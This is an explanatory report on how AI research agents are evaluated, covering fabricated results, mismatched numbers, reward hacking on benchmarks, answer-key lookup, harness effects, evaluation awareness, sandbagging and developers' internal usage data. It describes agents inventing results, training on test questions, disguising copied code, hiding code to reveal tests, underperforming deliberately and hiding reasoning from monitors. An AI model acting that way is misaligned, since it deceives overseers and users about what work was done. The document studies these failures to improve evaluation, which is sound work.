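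## Do models report their research results truthfully?

The reviewers could dispute the TabPFN agent's conclusion because its paper described the failed attempts behind it. Invented experiments would have been much harder to dispute, because a made-up result can look exactly like a real one in a paper. Someone has to check the files from the run to tell them apart.

### Checking a claim against the files

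An evaluator first splits the report into separate claims. For each one, the evaluator looks for the code that should have produced the result and for the output file, then compares both with the claim's wording. A claim is supported if the files match it, contradicted if they show something else, and unsupported if they aren't enough to tell.

Suppose the leaf agent makes four claims in one sentence. It writes that after 50 passes through the training photographs, its new classifier averaged 88% over three runs, compared with 81% for the old one, and that the new classifier also handles shade better.

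| Claim | What the files show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The old classifier gets 81% | Its test output says 81% | Supported |
| The new one averages 88% over three runs | The runs scored 88%, 86% and 84%, an average of 86% | Contradicted |
| Training took 50 passes | The log ends after 40 | Contradicted |
| The new one copes better with shade | No test separates shaded photographs | Unsupported |

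Someone who only searched the files for "88" would find it and might accept the second claim, so the evaluator also has to check what the number measures.

As in PaperBench, running the code again can expose results that the agent typed into a file instead of computing. The audit system in *Beyond the Text* (2026) compares the paper with the code, then runs the code and records each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced. A missing dataset, for example, could block a rerun even if the claim is true. *ScientistOne* (2026) also checks the bibliography, since agents can invent references as well as results.

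### Invented results in 2025

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) turned workshop topics from three leading machine-learning conferences into 201 research tasks. An agent had to propose an idea, plan the work, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the experimental stage of ten tasks. Two judging models with access to the code found that in eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments.

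The paper's summary gives this as 80% of cases, which is easy to misread as a result for all 201 tasks. The figure comes from only ten tasks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

In the logs, the agent often generated plausible numbers and carried on when a program crashed or a software package was missing, despite explicit instructions not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases from the text alone. One noticed that the paper gave a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The judging models caught more because they could read the code and logs.

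Three models each wrote ten complete papers, and their average scores were between 7.4 and 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness. Chen and colleagues also found that more than half of the papers from their own system described methods that the code didn't implement, and that half cited papers incorrectly or cited papers that nobody could find.

### What newer agents get wrong

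*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, the agent received a published paper, its code and data, and a direction for follow-up work suggested by one of the paper's authors. The instructions set out the rules for honest reporting, including a requirement that every number trace back to a log. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and a submission failed the integrity check if it broke any rule.

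Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, never passed. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent hadn't done. Only two submissions presented typed-in results as computed.

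The test is strict because a submission must meet all of its roughly 18 criteria. An agent that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 40% of the time. But strictness doesn't explain most of the failures, since the failing submissions missed about four criteria each on average. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, the three best agents passed on 13, nine and nine papers, and the other six still passed on none.

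A more awkward problem is that the model judging the submissions also came first. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six, but OpenAI's agents still did much better than the others. The ranking of the companies therefore looks more trustworthy than the pass rates.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

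Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked individual numbers by hand in 18 of the submissions. After they set aside numbers that weren't results, such as chosen settings, 211 remained. The agent's files supported 158 of these. Another 47 appeared in the files but measured something else, and the remaining six had no source there.

One paper reported an error of 0.045 that was really the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another credited the proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. A third reported that a method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the running time of a step, in seconds.

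Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so a missing number doesn't prove that the agents invented it.

Checking numbers by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote a program to do it. The program finds every entry in the result files that matches a reported number, then scores how well the words around the number fit the entry's label:

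score = s / √(u × c)

Here c is the number of distinct meaningful words around the claim, s is how many of them also appear in the entry's label, and u is the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the claim has six such words, the label has four and they share three, u is seven and the score is 3/√42, or 0.46. The program requires a score of at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583, and accepts the original value only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against coincidental matches in files with thousands of numbers.

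The table compares the program with a plain search and with Claude Opus 5.5, which read the same three candidate entries as the human checkers.

| Method | Accepted, of 158 supported numbers | Accepted, of 53 unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Program that compares words and nearby values | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 | 19 |

The plain search is nearly useless here because most of the wrong numbers do appear in the files. The program is more cautious than the model but rejects half of the good numbers, so a rejection calls for a closer look but shouldn't count as evidence of dishonesty.

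### Reported success on ten claims

A paper can also be wrong about what its results establish, even if every number is right. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten claims through a whole project, from literature review to finished paper. The project was to predict movement from brain recordings when the set of recorded neurons changes between sessions. Four claims were about how the method works and six were about what the experiments should show. The researchers set a criterion for each claim before any run. For example, the method had to keep at least 60% of its score when it could use only 20% of the recorded units.

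Agents logged each claim they considered established, and a judging model decided which criteria the agents had met. Two agents ran GPT-5.5 with added research skills, one using a collection called Orchestra and the other using *ARIS* (2026), which includes an audit that compares claims with evidence. The table shows the first run of seven of the nine systems and omits the other two, which reported no successes and met no criteria.

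| Agent | Claims reported as established | Met, judged by Claude Opus 5 | Met, judged by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 with ARIS | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 with Orchestra | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol met its three criteria within 16 minutes of starting the experiments. Between about 46 and 91 minutes, the number of successes it reported rose from three to eight, but it met no more criteria. ARIS's audit is advisory and doesn't stop a run, which may be one reason it didn't prevent the same gap between reported successes and criteria met.

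The gap does not amount to five false reports, because the agents wrote their own claims from a research brief and the evaluators kept the official criteria out of their workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its method with 70% of the units but never with 20%, because it hadn't seen that the 20% test was required. It also measured speed for only one of the three subjects the criterion covered. Its reports may have been accurate for the narrower claims it had set itself. The main comparison is more worrying, because its method still lost to one of the agent's own baselines on one subject.

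The judge also looked for fabricated experiments, leaked answers and other violations. It confirmed only one across the scored runs, in which GPT-5.5 plotted a figure from a different file than the one named in its caption. On a second project with eleven claims, GPT-5.6 Sol met every criterion and GPT-6 Astra met none, so a single project is a poor basis for ranking models.

### Mistakes, exaggerations and lies

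A false statement can be an honest mistake, an exaggeration or a lie, and evaluators usually need the transcript to tell which.

Lee and colleagues give a clear example of what appears to be an honest mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the script that launched the runs. It then wrote a program to check that everything had finished, but the program used the list in that same script, so it could not detect the missing four. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

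An exaggeration goes further than the evidence without inventing any, like the leaf agent's remark about shade. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) treats overly strong generalisations and imprecise wording as minor errors, and wrong numbers, fabricated results and wrong descriptions of methods as major ones. This scale reasonably reflects how much an error matters to readers, but it doesn't measure intent. An agent may get a number wrong by miscopying it, or use imprecise wording to hide a failed test.

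To show that an agent knowingly made a false statement, an evaluator needs evidence that the agent had seen the truth and reported something else. The MLR-Bench logs nearly provide this, since the agent generated substitute results after its experiment failed. But a separate model call wrote the paper from the experimental outputs, and the writing model may have taken those results to be real. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe stronger evidence from *InnovationEval*, a 2026 case study by Owen. The agents in that study trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of the practice.

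A transcript without such an admission doesn't prove honesty, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Evaluators could also check whether the errors favour the agent's method. Random errors should make the method look worse about as often as better. If nearly all of the 47 misplaced numbers made it look better, carelessness alone would be unlikely to explain them, though the agent might still have checked disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones.

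*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agents in the CRUX runs gave up their more marketable claims as the evidence turned against them. Before the runs, seven of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep changing the analysis until something looked significant. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft. Both lead agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, which failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. The two studies applied different standards, but the contrast suggests that a model's honesty in one setup doesn't reliably predict its honesty in another.

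### Rewarding a separate confession

If training rewards a model for work that looks successful, admitting a shortcut can lower its reward. In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to remove that penalty. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated on a test could therefore keep the reward for passing and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

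In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its violations.

A model can also confess only what it has noticed, so Claude Fable 5 could have confessed honestly and still reported that all 41 runs were finished.

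## What makes the scores misleading?

A score can be wrong even when the agent's report is honest. If the leaf agent trained on the test photographs and admitted it, a program that only runs the classifier would still give it full marks. Other faults, such as an impossible task or a harness that stops the agent too soon, lower scores.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the intended task. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found many examples in work that AI companies do themselves. An agent receives a small language model that has only learned to continue text, and has ten hours on one powerful graphics card to train it for a particular benchmark. The agent can search the web and choose any training method, but it may not train on the benchmark's test questions or hand in a different model. Each agent faces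 all 28 combinations of four small models and seven benchmarks.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had trained for general use scored 51.1%. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1%, so the agent's gain is less impressive than it looks. Without the examples, the untrained models had often failed by giving answers in the wrong format.

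The average gives each benchmark a weight:

weight = 1 / (developer's version − untrained model)

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, makes up about 22% of the total because the developers' training raised its score only from 8.5% to 36.2%. An agent that only made the small models memorise the GPQA answers would therefore average about 28%, more than the best agent in the study. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 tried something close to this. It loaded all 448 GPQA questions as training data, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit.

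To catch such runs, a judging model inspects each agent's code and data, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. In an audit of newly added agents, the judge raised 23 flags across five of them. Some agents had copied test questions into their training data and labelled them "synthetic". Others had studied which test questions the small model got wrong and written training examples aimed at those. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied programming problems, which made the copying harder to detect. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own.

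Some violations were not deliberate cheating. One benchmark's public dataset has a part named "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise this. In another run, the same model noted after two and a half hours that the rules forbade using OpenAI's models to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, with its own attempts still failing, it used them anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was no longer in the text the model could see. The benchmark's September 2026 version has separate judging rules for this kind of use, according to the references in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026).

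Rank and colleagues also suggest, on weak evidence, that more capable agents break more rules. They base this on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, while the much weaker Kimi and MiniMax agents had several. Opus 4.6 also had three times as many runs as those two. Other evidence is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares two studies that found more capable models cheat more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found they cheat less.

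### How to count a run that cheated

An evaluator who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent honestly completes three of ten long tasks, cheats on five and fails two. If the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, the agent's success rate is 30%. Counting them as successes gives 80%, and leaving them out gives three of the remaining five tasks, or 60%.

Cheating can make a model's scores misleading. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

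| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This reflects what a user would get, since the agent didn't do the job, but it can understate ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

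Any such correction depends on finding the cheats. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and uses models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Any cheat that goes unflagged still counts as a success.

Cheating can be common enough to make scores misleading. According to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. At that rate, 50 apparent successes would include only 42 real ones. Cheating can also distort measures of self-assessment. In one incident, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and then widened its confidence interval so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". An evaluator checking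 calibration would have taken that interval to be the agent's real uncertainty.

Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Rogero reproduces METR figures from 2025 in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added, and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Restricting what the agent can reach is more reliable. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a set of seven machine-learning tasks, keeps the official scoring script and data outside the agent's workspace. The researchers also check the agent's commands, logs and files afterwards and disqualify runs that broke the rules.

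Evaluators can also measure a model's tendency to cheat separately from its skill. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether agents take them. It notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules are so specific that they look like patches for earlier misbehaviour. Such rules stop known cheats but not others.

### Impossible and faulty tasks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had been looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

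An impossible task lowers an honest agent's score, while an agent that finds a way around the scorer can still pass. A faulty test can also raise scores. Suppose an agent can do 60% of sound tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, it will score 54%. If one in ten instead has a test that accepts anything, it will score 64%. These errors become more serious as models improve. With one impossible task in ten, an agent that scores 88% is only two points below the highest score it can honestly get, so the benchmark can hardly show any further progress.

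Epoch AI now reviews other groups' benchmarks for faults. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*, one "verified" and three "flawed". Epoch AI didn't have enough information to judge four other benchmarks. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are in general, and readers can't tell from a "flawed" verdict alone whether the scores are too high or too low. But the verdict is a good reason to look for the specific fault before relying on a small difference between models.

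Removing the impossible tasks from the example above would raise the agent's score from 54% to 60% without any change in the model. To keep a trend meaningful, the evaluator has to rerun older models on the corrected set, as METR did with 14 models for its January revision.

### Answers the model has seen or can find

A sound task can become easy if its solution is public. The repairs in SWE-bench Pro come from real software projects, so the original solutions may be online or in a model's training data. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding software, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. A model reviewed the transcripts and classified 63% of the successful repairs as retrieved from a known solution rather than worked out.

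If an agent completes 70 of 100 repairs and 63% of those use a known solution, it has worked out about 26 itself. Without looking up any solutions, it could have completed somewhere between about 26 and 70, because it might have solved some of the others on its own. Its self-assessment may also look better than it is. An agent that has found the official repair has good reason to be confident, but that confidence is weak evidence of how well it would judge a repair it had to invent.

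Agents can also search for the benchmark. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that its question came from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, and looked for the answer key online. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. Blocking the obvious method isn't always enough. When the developers of the Chinese Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, where many projects keep their code, their agents tried other commands.

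Cutting off the internet prevents a model from searching but doesn't remove what it learned in training. To control for that knowledge, an evaluator needs new material, such as the unpublished papers in the CRUX study. Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card video game nearly ten years old, and then its sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out in 2026. At the hardest settings, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the old game and 35% in the new one.

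The new game's hardest setting is easier, so the raw increase in Astra's win rate doesn't mean much. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best human players win about 85% of runs in the old game and 95% in the new one. Astra won about a fifth as often as these players in the old game and more than a third as often in the new one. If its results had come mainly from memorised advice about the old game, it should have fallen further behind them in the new one. However, the two games have much in common, so some old advice probably still helped.

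### The harness around the model

A model may also fail because its harness, the software around it, doesn't let it do the work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested which parts of a harness matter by changing the harness while keeping the models, time and hardware the same. Most of the tests used competitions from MLE-bench, where an agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human competitors.

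By far the largest improvement came from letting the model read files, run its own code and fix errors, instead of having it write a complete program for other software to run. Elaborate strategies for choosing which solution to improve next made little difference. The best and worst of four such strategies were only 2.7 percentile points apart, which could be chance. With every leading model tested, a single agent that worked through the whole 24 hours with a few simple tools did at least as well as four specialised research harnesses. The single agent had a lower average than one of those harnesses only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and even then the uncertainty ranges for medals overlapped.

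The researchers also tried adding more agents. An agent can make many submissions in a day, so the researchers calculated two scores. The first uses the submission that did best on the agent's own validation data, and is the score that matters in practice. The second uses the submission with the best hidden test score, which nobody would know in real work. The table shows the share of 14 competitions in which GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, won a medal.

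| Setup | Agent's choice | Best by hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that exchange messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The three agents that exchanged messages produced medal-winning work more often than they chose it, so reporting only the hidden best would hide a failure of self-assessment. The score for the work an agent chose is also misleading on its own, because it mixes the ability to produce good work with the ability to recognise it. Reporting both scores separates these abilities.

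On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. The untrained models scored almost the same as that, so the agent in OpenCode had achieved practically nothing. Many of the PostTrainBench agents stopped hours before the time limit. Brilliantov and colleagues also built their simple agent on OpenCode, but they used newer models and told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The PostTrainBench result is compatible with the finding that harnesses matter little if a harness matters mostly when it keeps the model from finishing the job.

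Even a routine software change can change a score. When METR ran its original tasks on a new testing platform, o3's time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found a statistically significant difference in task scores for only two of the five models it compared, o3 and GPT-4o, both of which did better on the old platform. It now tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then tests the model on different tasks, so that it doesn't adjust the harness to the tasks it scores.

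Notes from earlier work are another part of the harness that can change a ranking. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 long engineering and research tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Access to experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017. A benchmark that starts every run with an empty memory will therefore underrate an agent that learns well from earlier projects, and may overrate one that does worse with its own notes.

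### Tokens and time

A model that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have completed with a larger budget. METR checks for this before it publishes a result. On PostTrainBench, raising the effort setting of GPT-5.3 Codex from medium to high increased its score from 13.8% to 17.8% and used 2.8 times as many tokens. The choice of setting could therefore change how the model ranks against others.

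More effort doesn't always raise a model's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% at medium effort and 17.2% at high effort, where it used almost twice as many tokens. Rank and colleagues think this is because longer sessions forced the harness to condense the earlier record more often, which could lose useful details. The difference is about as large as the variation between the model's runs, so it may also be due to chance.

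Longer time limits help only agents that use the time. With one hour per task, agents averaged 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max continued to improve up to the ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often finished in less than ten. A score at one limit therefore can't show whether an agent needed more time or wrongly decided it was done. Reporting scores at several time and token limits, along with the amounts used, would be more informative.

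### The best of several attempts

Results also vary from run to run, so reporting only the best run makes a model look better than it usually performs. Suppose one agent scores 74, 75 and 76 on three attempts and another scores 50, 70 and 90. The first has the higher average, 75 to 70, but the second would rank higher if only the best runs were reported, 90 to 76.

Li and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on every task, for 756 runs in total. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 when they averaged the three attempts, but only 0.122 when they took the best. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 shrank from 0.076 to 0.018 with the same change. On tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics cards, Claude had the higher average score but GPT had the higher best score.

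Some of this variation came from the harness. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code scored more consistently in their developers' own harnesses than in the shared one, but their best scores hardly changed. Comparing models by their average scores in one shared harness may therefore underrate those that work more reliably in other harnesses.

The best score from three runs is a fair measure if the user can run the agent three times and has a reliable way to pick the best result, such as comparing the programs' running times. It is misleading if the user will run the agent only once or can't tell which attempt succeeded. Kampa and colleagues report the average of five runs as their main score, along with the share of runs that produced a valid result. Luck still affects their scores, because for four of their seven tasks, the official score uses the validation data instead of a separate test set, and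 the harness picks the best version of the classifier or other model from each run.

### A model that suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested or changed its behavior as a result.

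A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most for tests of honesty, because they measure what the model chooses to do. Suppose a model hides failed experiments in 20% of its reports in ordinary use, but in only 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, the evaluator will measure a rate of about 2.7% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20%). That is less than a seventh of the rate in ordinary use, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error.

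A model that appears to cheat less may not be more honest. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training could explain this drop, but the models may also have become better at recognising tests or hiding their cheating. METR had raised this concern in June, when it warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults than GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour.

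Records of real use are less exposed to this problem because the user has a real job to do. Rogero describes a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, that searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. But the right answer to a real task isn't always known in advance, so studies of such records are likely to miss some false reports.

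A model's suspicion that it is being tested has less effect on tests of skill. A model can't prove a theorem or train a better classifier just by recognising a test, and research benchmarks usually make the test obvious anyway, with a time limit, a scoring script and instructions about what counts. Awareness can still raise a score if the model uses it to find the answer key, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp, or if the model works more carefully than it would for an ordinary user.

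A model can also lower its score by underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It might have a reason to do this if a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. In a 2025 experiment that Rank and colleagues cite, Gasteiger and colleagues showed that models can sandbag machine-learning experiments without being caught by another model that wasn't specially prepared to detect it. This isn't evidence that models sandbag in ordinary evaluations, but it does mean that a low research score doesn't by itself prove low ability.

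An evaluator could test whether awareness of being tested affects research scores by giving agents the same projects with one of two randomly assigned descriptions. One would present the project as a benchmark and the other as work for a real client. The evaluator would also need to check that the client description made agents less likely to suspect a test. A clear difference in scores would then show an effect, and its direction would suggest whether the models had tried harder in tests or held back.

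A small effect would be expensive to detect. If agents succeed about half the time, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference would take about 1,600 runs under each description. At $43 a run, the average cost of an attempt at BixBench3 in August, the experiment would cost nearly $140,000.

Detecting sandbagging would require further evidence, because an agent that suspected it was being tested under both descriptions might hold back equally in both. One sign would be a model that fails simple steps but completes harder ones that depend on the same skill. Another would be a large jump in score after too little extra training to have taught the missing skill. A model might state the intention openly in its written reasoning, but Rogero notes that developers who penalise suspicious reasoning during training can teach a model to hide it while the behaviour continues. METR therefore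 viewed it favourably that OpenAI had not penalised such reasoning when training GPT-5.6 Sol.

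## What do AI developers' own records show about research done by their models?

AI developers can see how agents behave in ordinary work without simulating it, because their own researchers give agents real jobs every day and the company keeps the records. These jobs involve the vague instructions, half-finished code and internal tools that benchmarks leave out, and most have no published answer for a model to memorise. But they also have no grader, so someone has to work out afterwards whether the agent succeeded. Outsiders see only the results that the company publishes.

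### Use, success and pace

AI developers' records cover three quantities that can change independently. Use is how much work people give to agents, counted in tokens, money or running time. Task success is the share of that work the agents complete. The pace of research is how fast the company's models improve. For the researcher with the leaf classifier, use is the cost of the overnight run, task success is whether the new classifier works on new photographs, and pace is how much better her classifiers get in a year. If she paid for twice as many bad experiments, use would double but the pace would stay the same.

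OpenAI researchers' use of AI models rose quickly in 2026. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and OpenAI calculated that agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. By the November report the median was $2,400 a day, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. More expensive models and more agents running in parallel also raise these figures, so the fourfold rise in about three months doesn't mean that four times as much research was done.

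Total computing power can also fail to reflect changes in the research. In August, new security rules reduced the number of graphics cards that OpenAI allotted to reinforcement learning on its Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed cards, so the total hardly changed even though researchers were working on different things.

Counts of activity come a little closer to measuring research. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. This drop in requests is good evidence that agents can solve infrastructure problems, which used to hold up experiments.

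The November report lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs", alongside OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Of these, only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

Lines of code are especially hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Suppose a project takes ten days, with four spent writing code, three waiting on training runs and three deciding what to do next. If an agent writes the code eight times as fast, the project still takes 6.5 days, so research goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

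In that example, the amount of code per day would also rise only about 1.5-fold. An eightfold rise in merged code therefore means that engineers finish many more projects or put more code into each one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If an agent needs three lines where a person needed one, the eightfold rise in code represents less than a threefold rise in work done.

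### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI uses an agent to classify the sessions in which researchers gave work to other agents. This agent estimates how long a person would have needed to do the work and looks for evidence of whether the work succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome and groups the rest by estimated human time. In the September report, OpenAI also left out any point on the trend with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

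For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for model-serving code.

Leaving out the uncertain sessions could greatly distort the published success rate. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 32 clearly succeed, 38 clearly fail and 30 leave no clear evidence. The published rate would be 32/70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The omitted sessions might be mostly failures, if researchers abandon bad results without saying so, or mostly successes, if researchers close the window once they have a useful answer.

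The classifier can also be wrong about the sessions it does count. If agents succeed 40% of the time, and the classifier labels every success correctly but also labels one failure in ten as a success, the measured rate is again 46%. If newer agents write more convincing reports of failed work, the classifier may mislabel more of their failures, and the measured rate will then rise faster than the true rate.

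The time estimates are another source of error, because they determine which jobs go in the two-to-four-hour group. If the classifier estimates that a one-hour job would take a person three hours, that job will probably make the agents look more capable than they are. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary.

### When researchers hand over different work

Even with a perfect classifier, the success rate depends on which jobs researchers choose to give agents, such as how many involve monitoring training runs and how many involve writing difficult code.

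| Month | Monitoring jobs | Coding jobs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, with 80% success | 80, with 20% success | 32% |
| Second | 60, with 80% success | 40, with 20% success | 56% |
| Third | 20, with 90% success | 80, with 30% success | 42% |

The overall rate rises by 24 points between the first and second months, although the agents are no better at either kind of work. In the third month they are better at both, but the rate falls by 14 points because researchers trust them with more of the difficult code.

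Both kinds of change may have happened at OpenAI. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably on technical help and on monitoring runs, the work with the 79% success rate. Researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the rate. Grouping jobs by human time removes some of the effect of longer tasks, but a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job still fall in the same group. OpenAI could remove more of the effect by calculating a monthly success rate for each kind of work and averaging those rates with fixed weights.

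The 46% also excludes the jobs that researchers kept for themselves. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) correctly describes the jobs as delegated, but readers could take its headline to mean that agents can do nearly half of all research tasks of that length. If researchers delegate 60 of 100 such tasks and agents complete 46% of those, agents have done about 28 of the 100.

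A doubling from 23% to 46% in seven months is still large. Only a big shift in delegation or in the classifier's errors could explain all of it. Agents also improved on METR's fixed tasks over the same period.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

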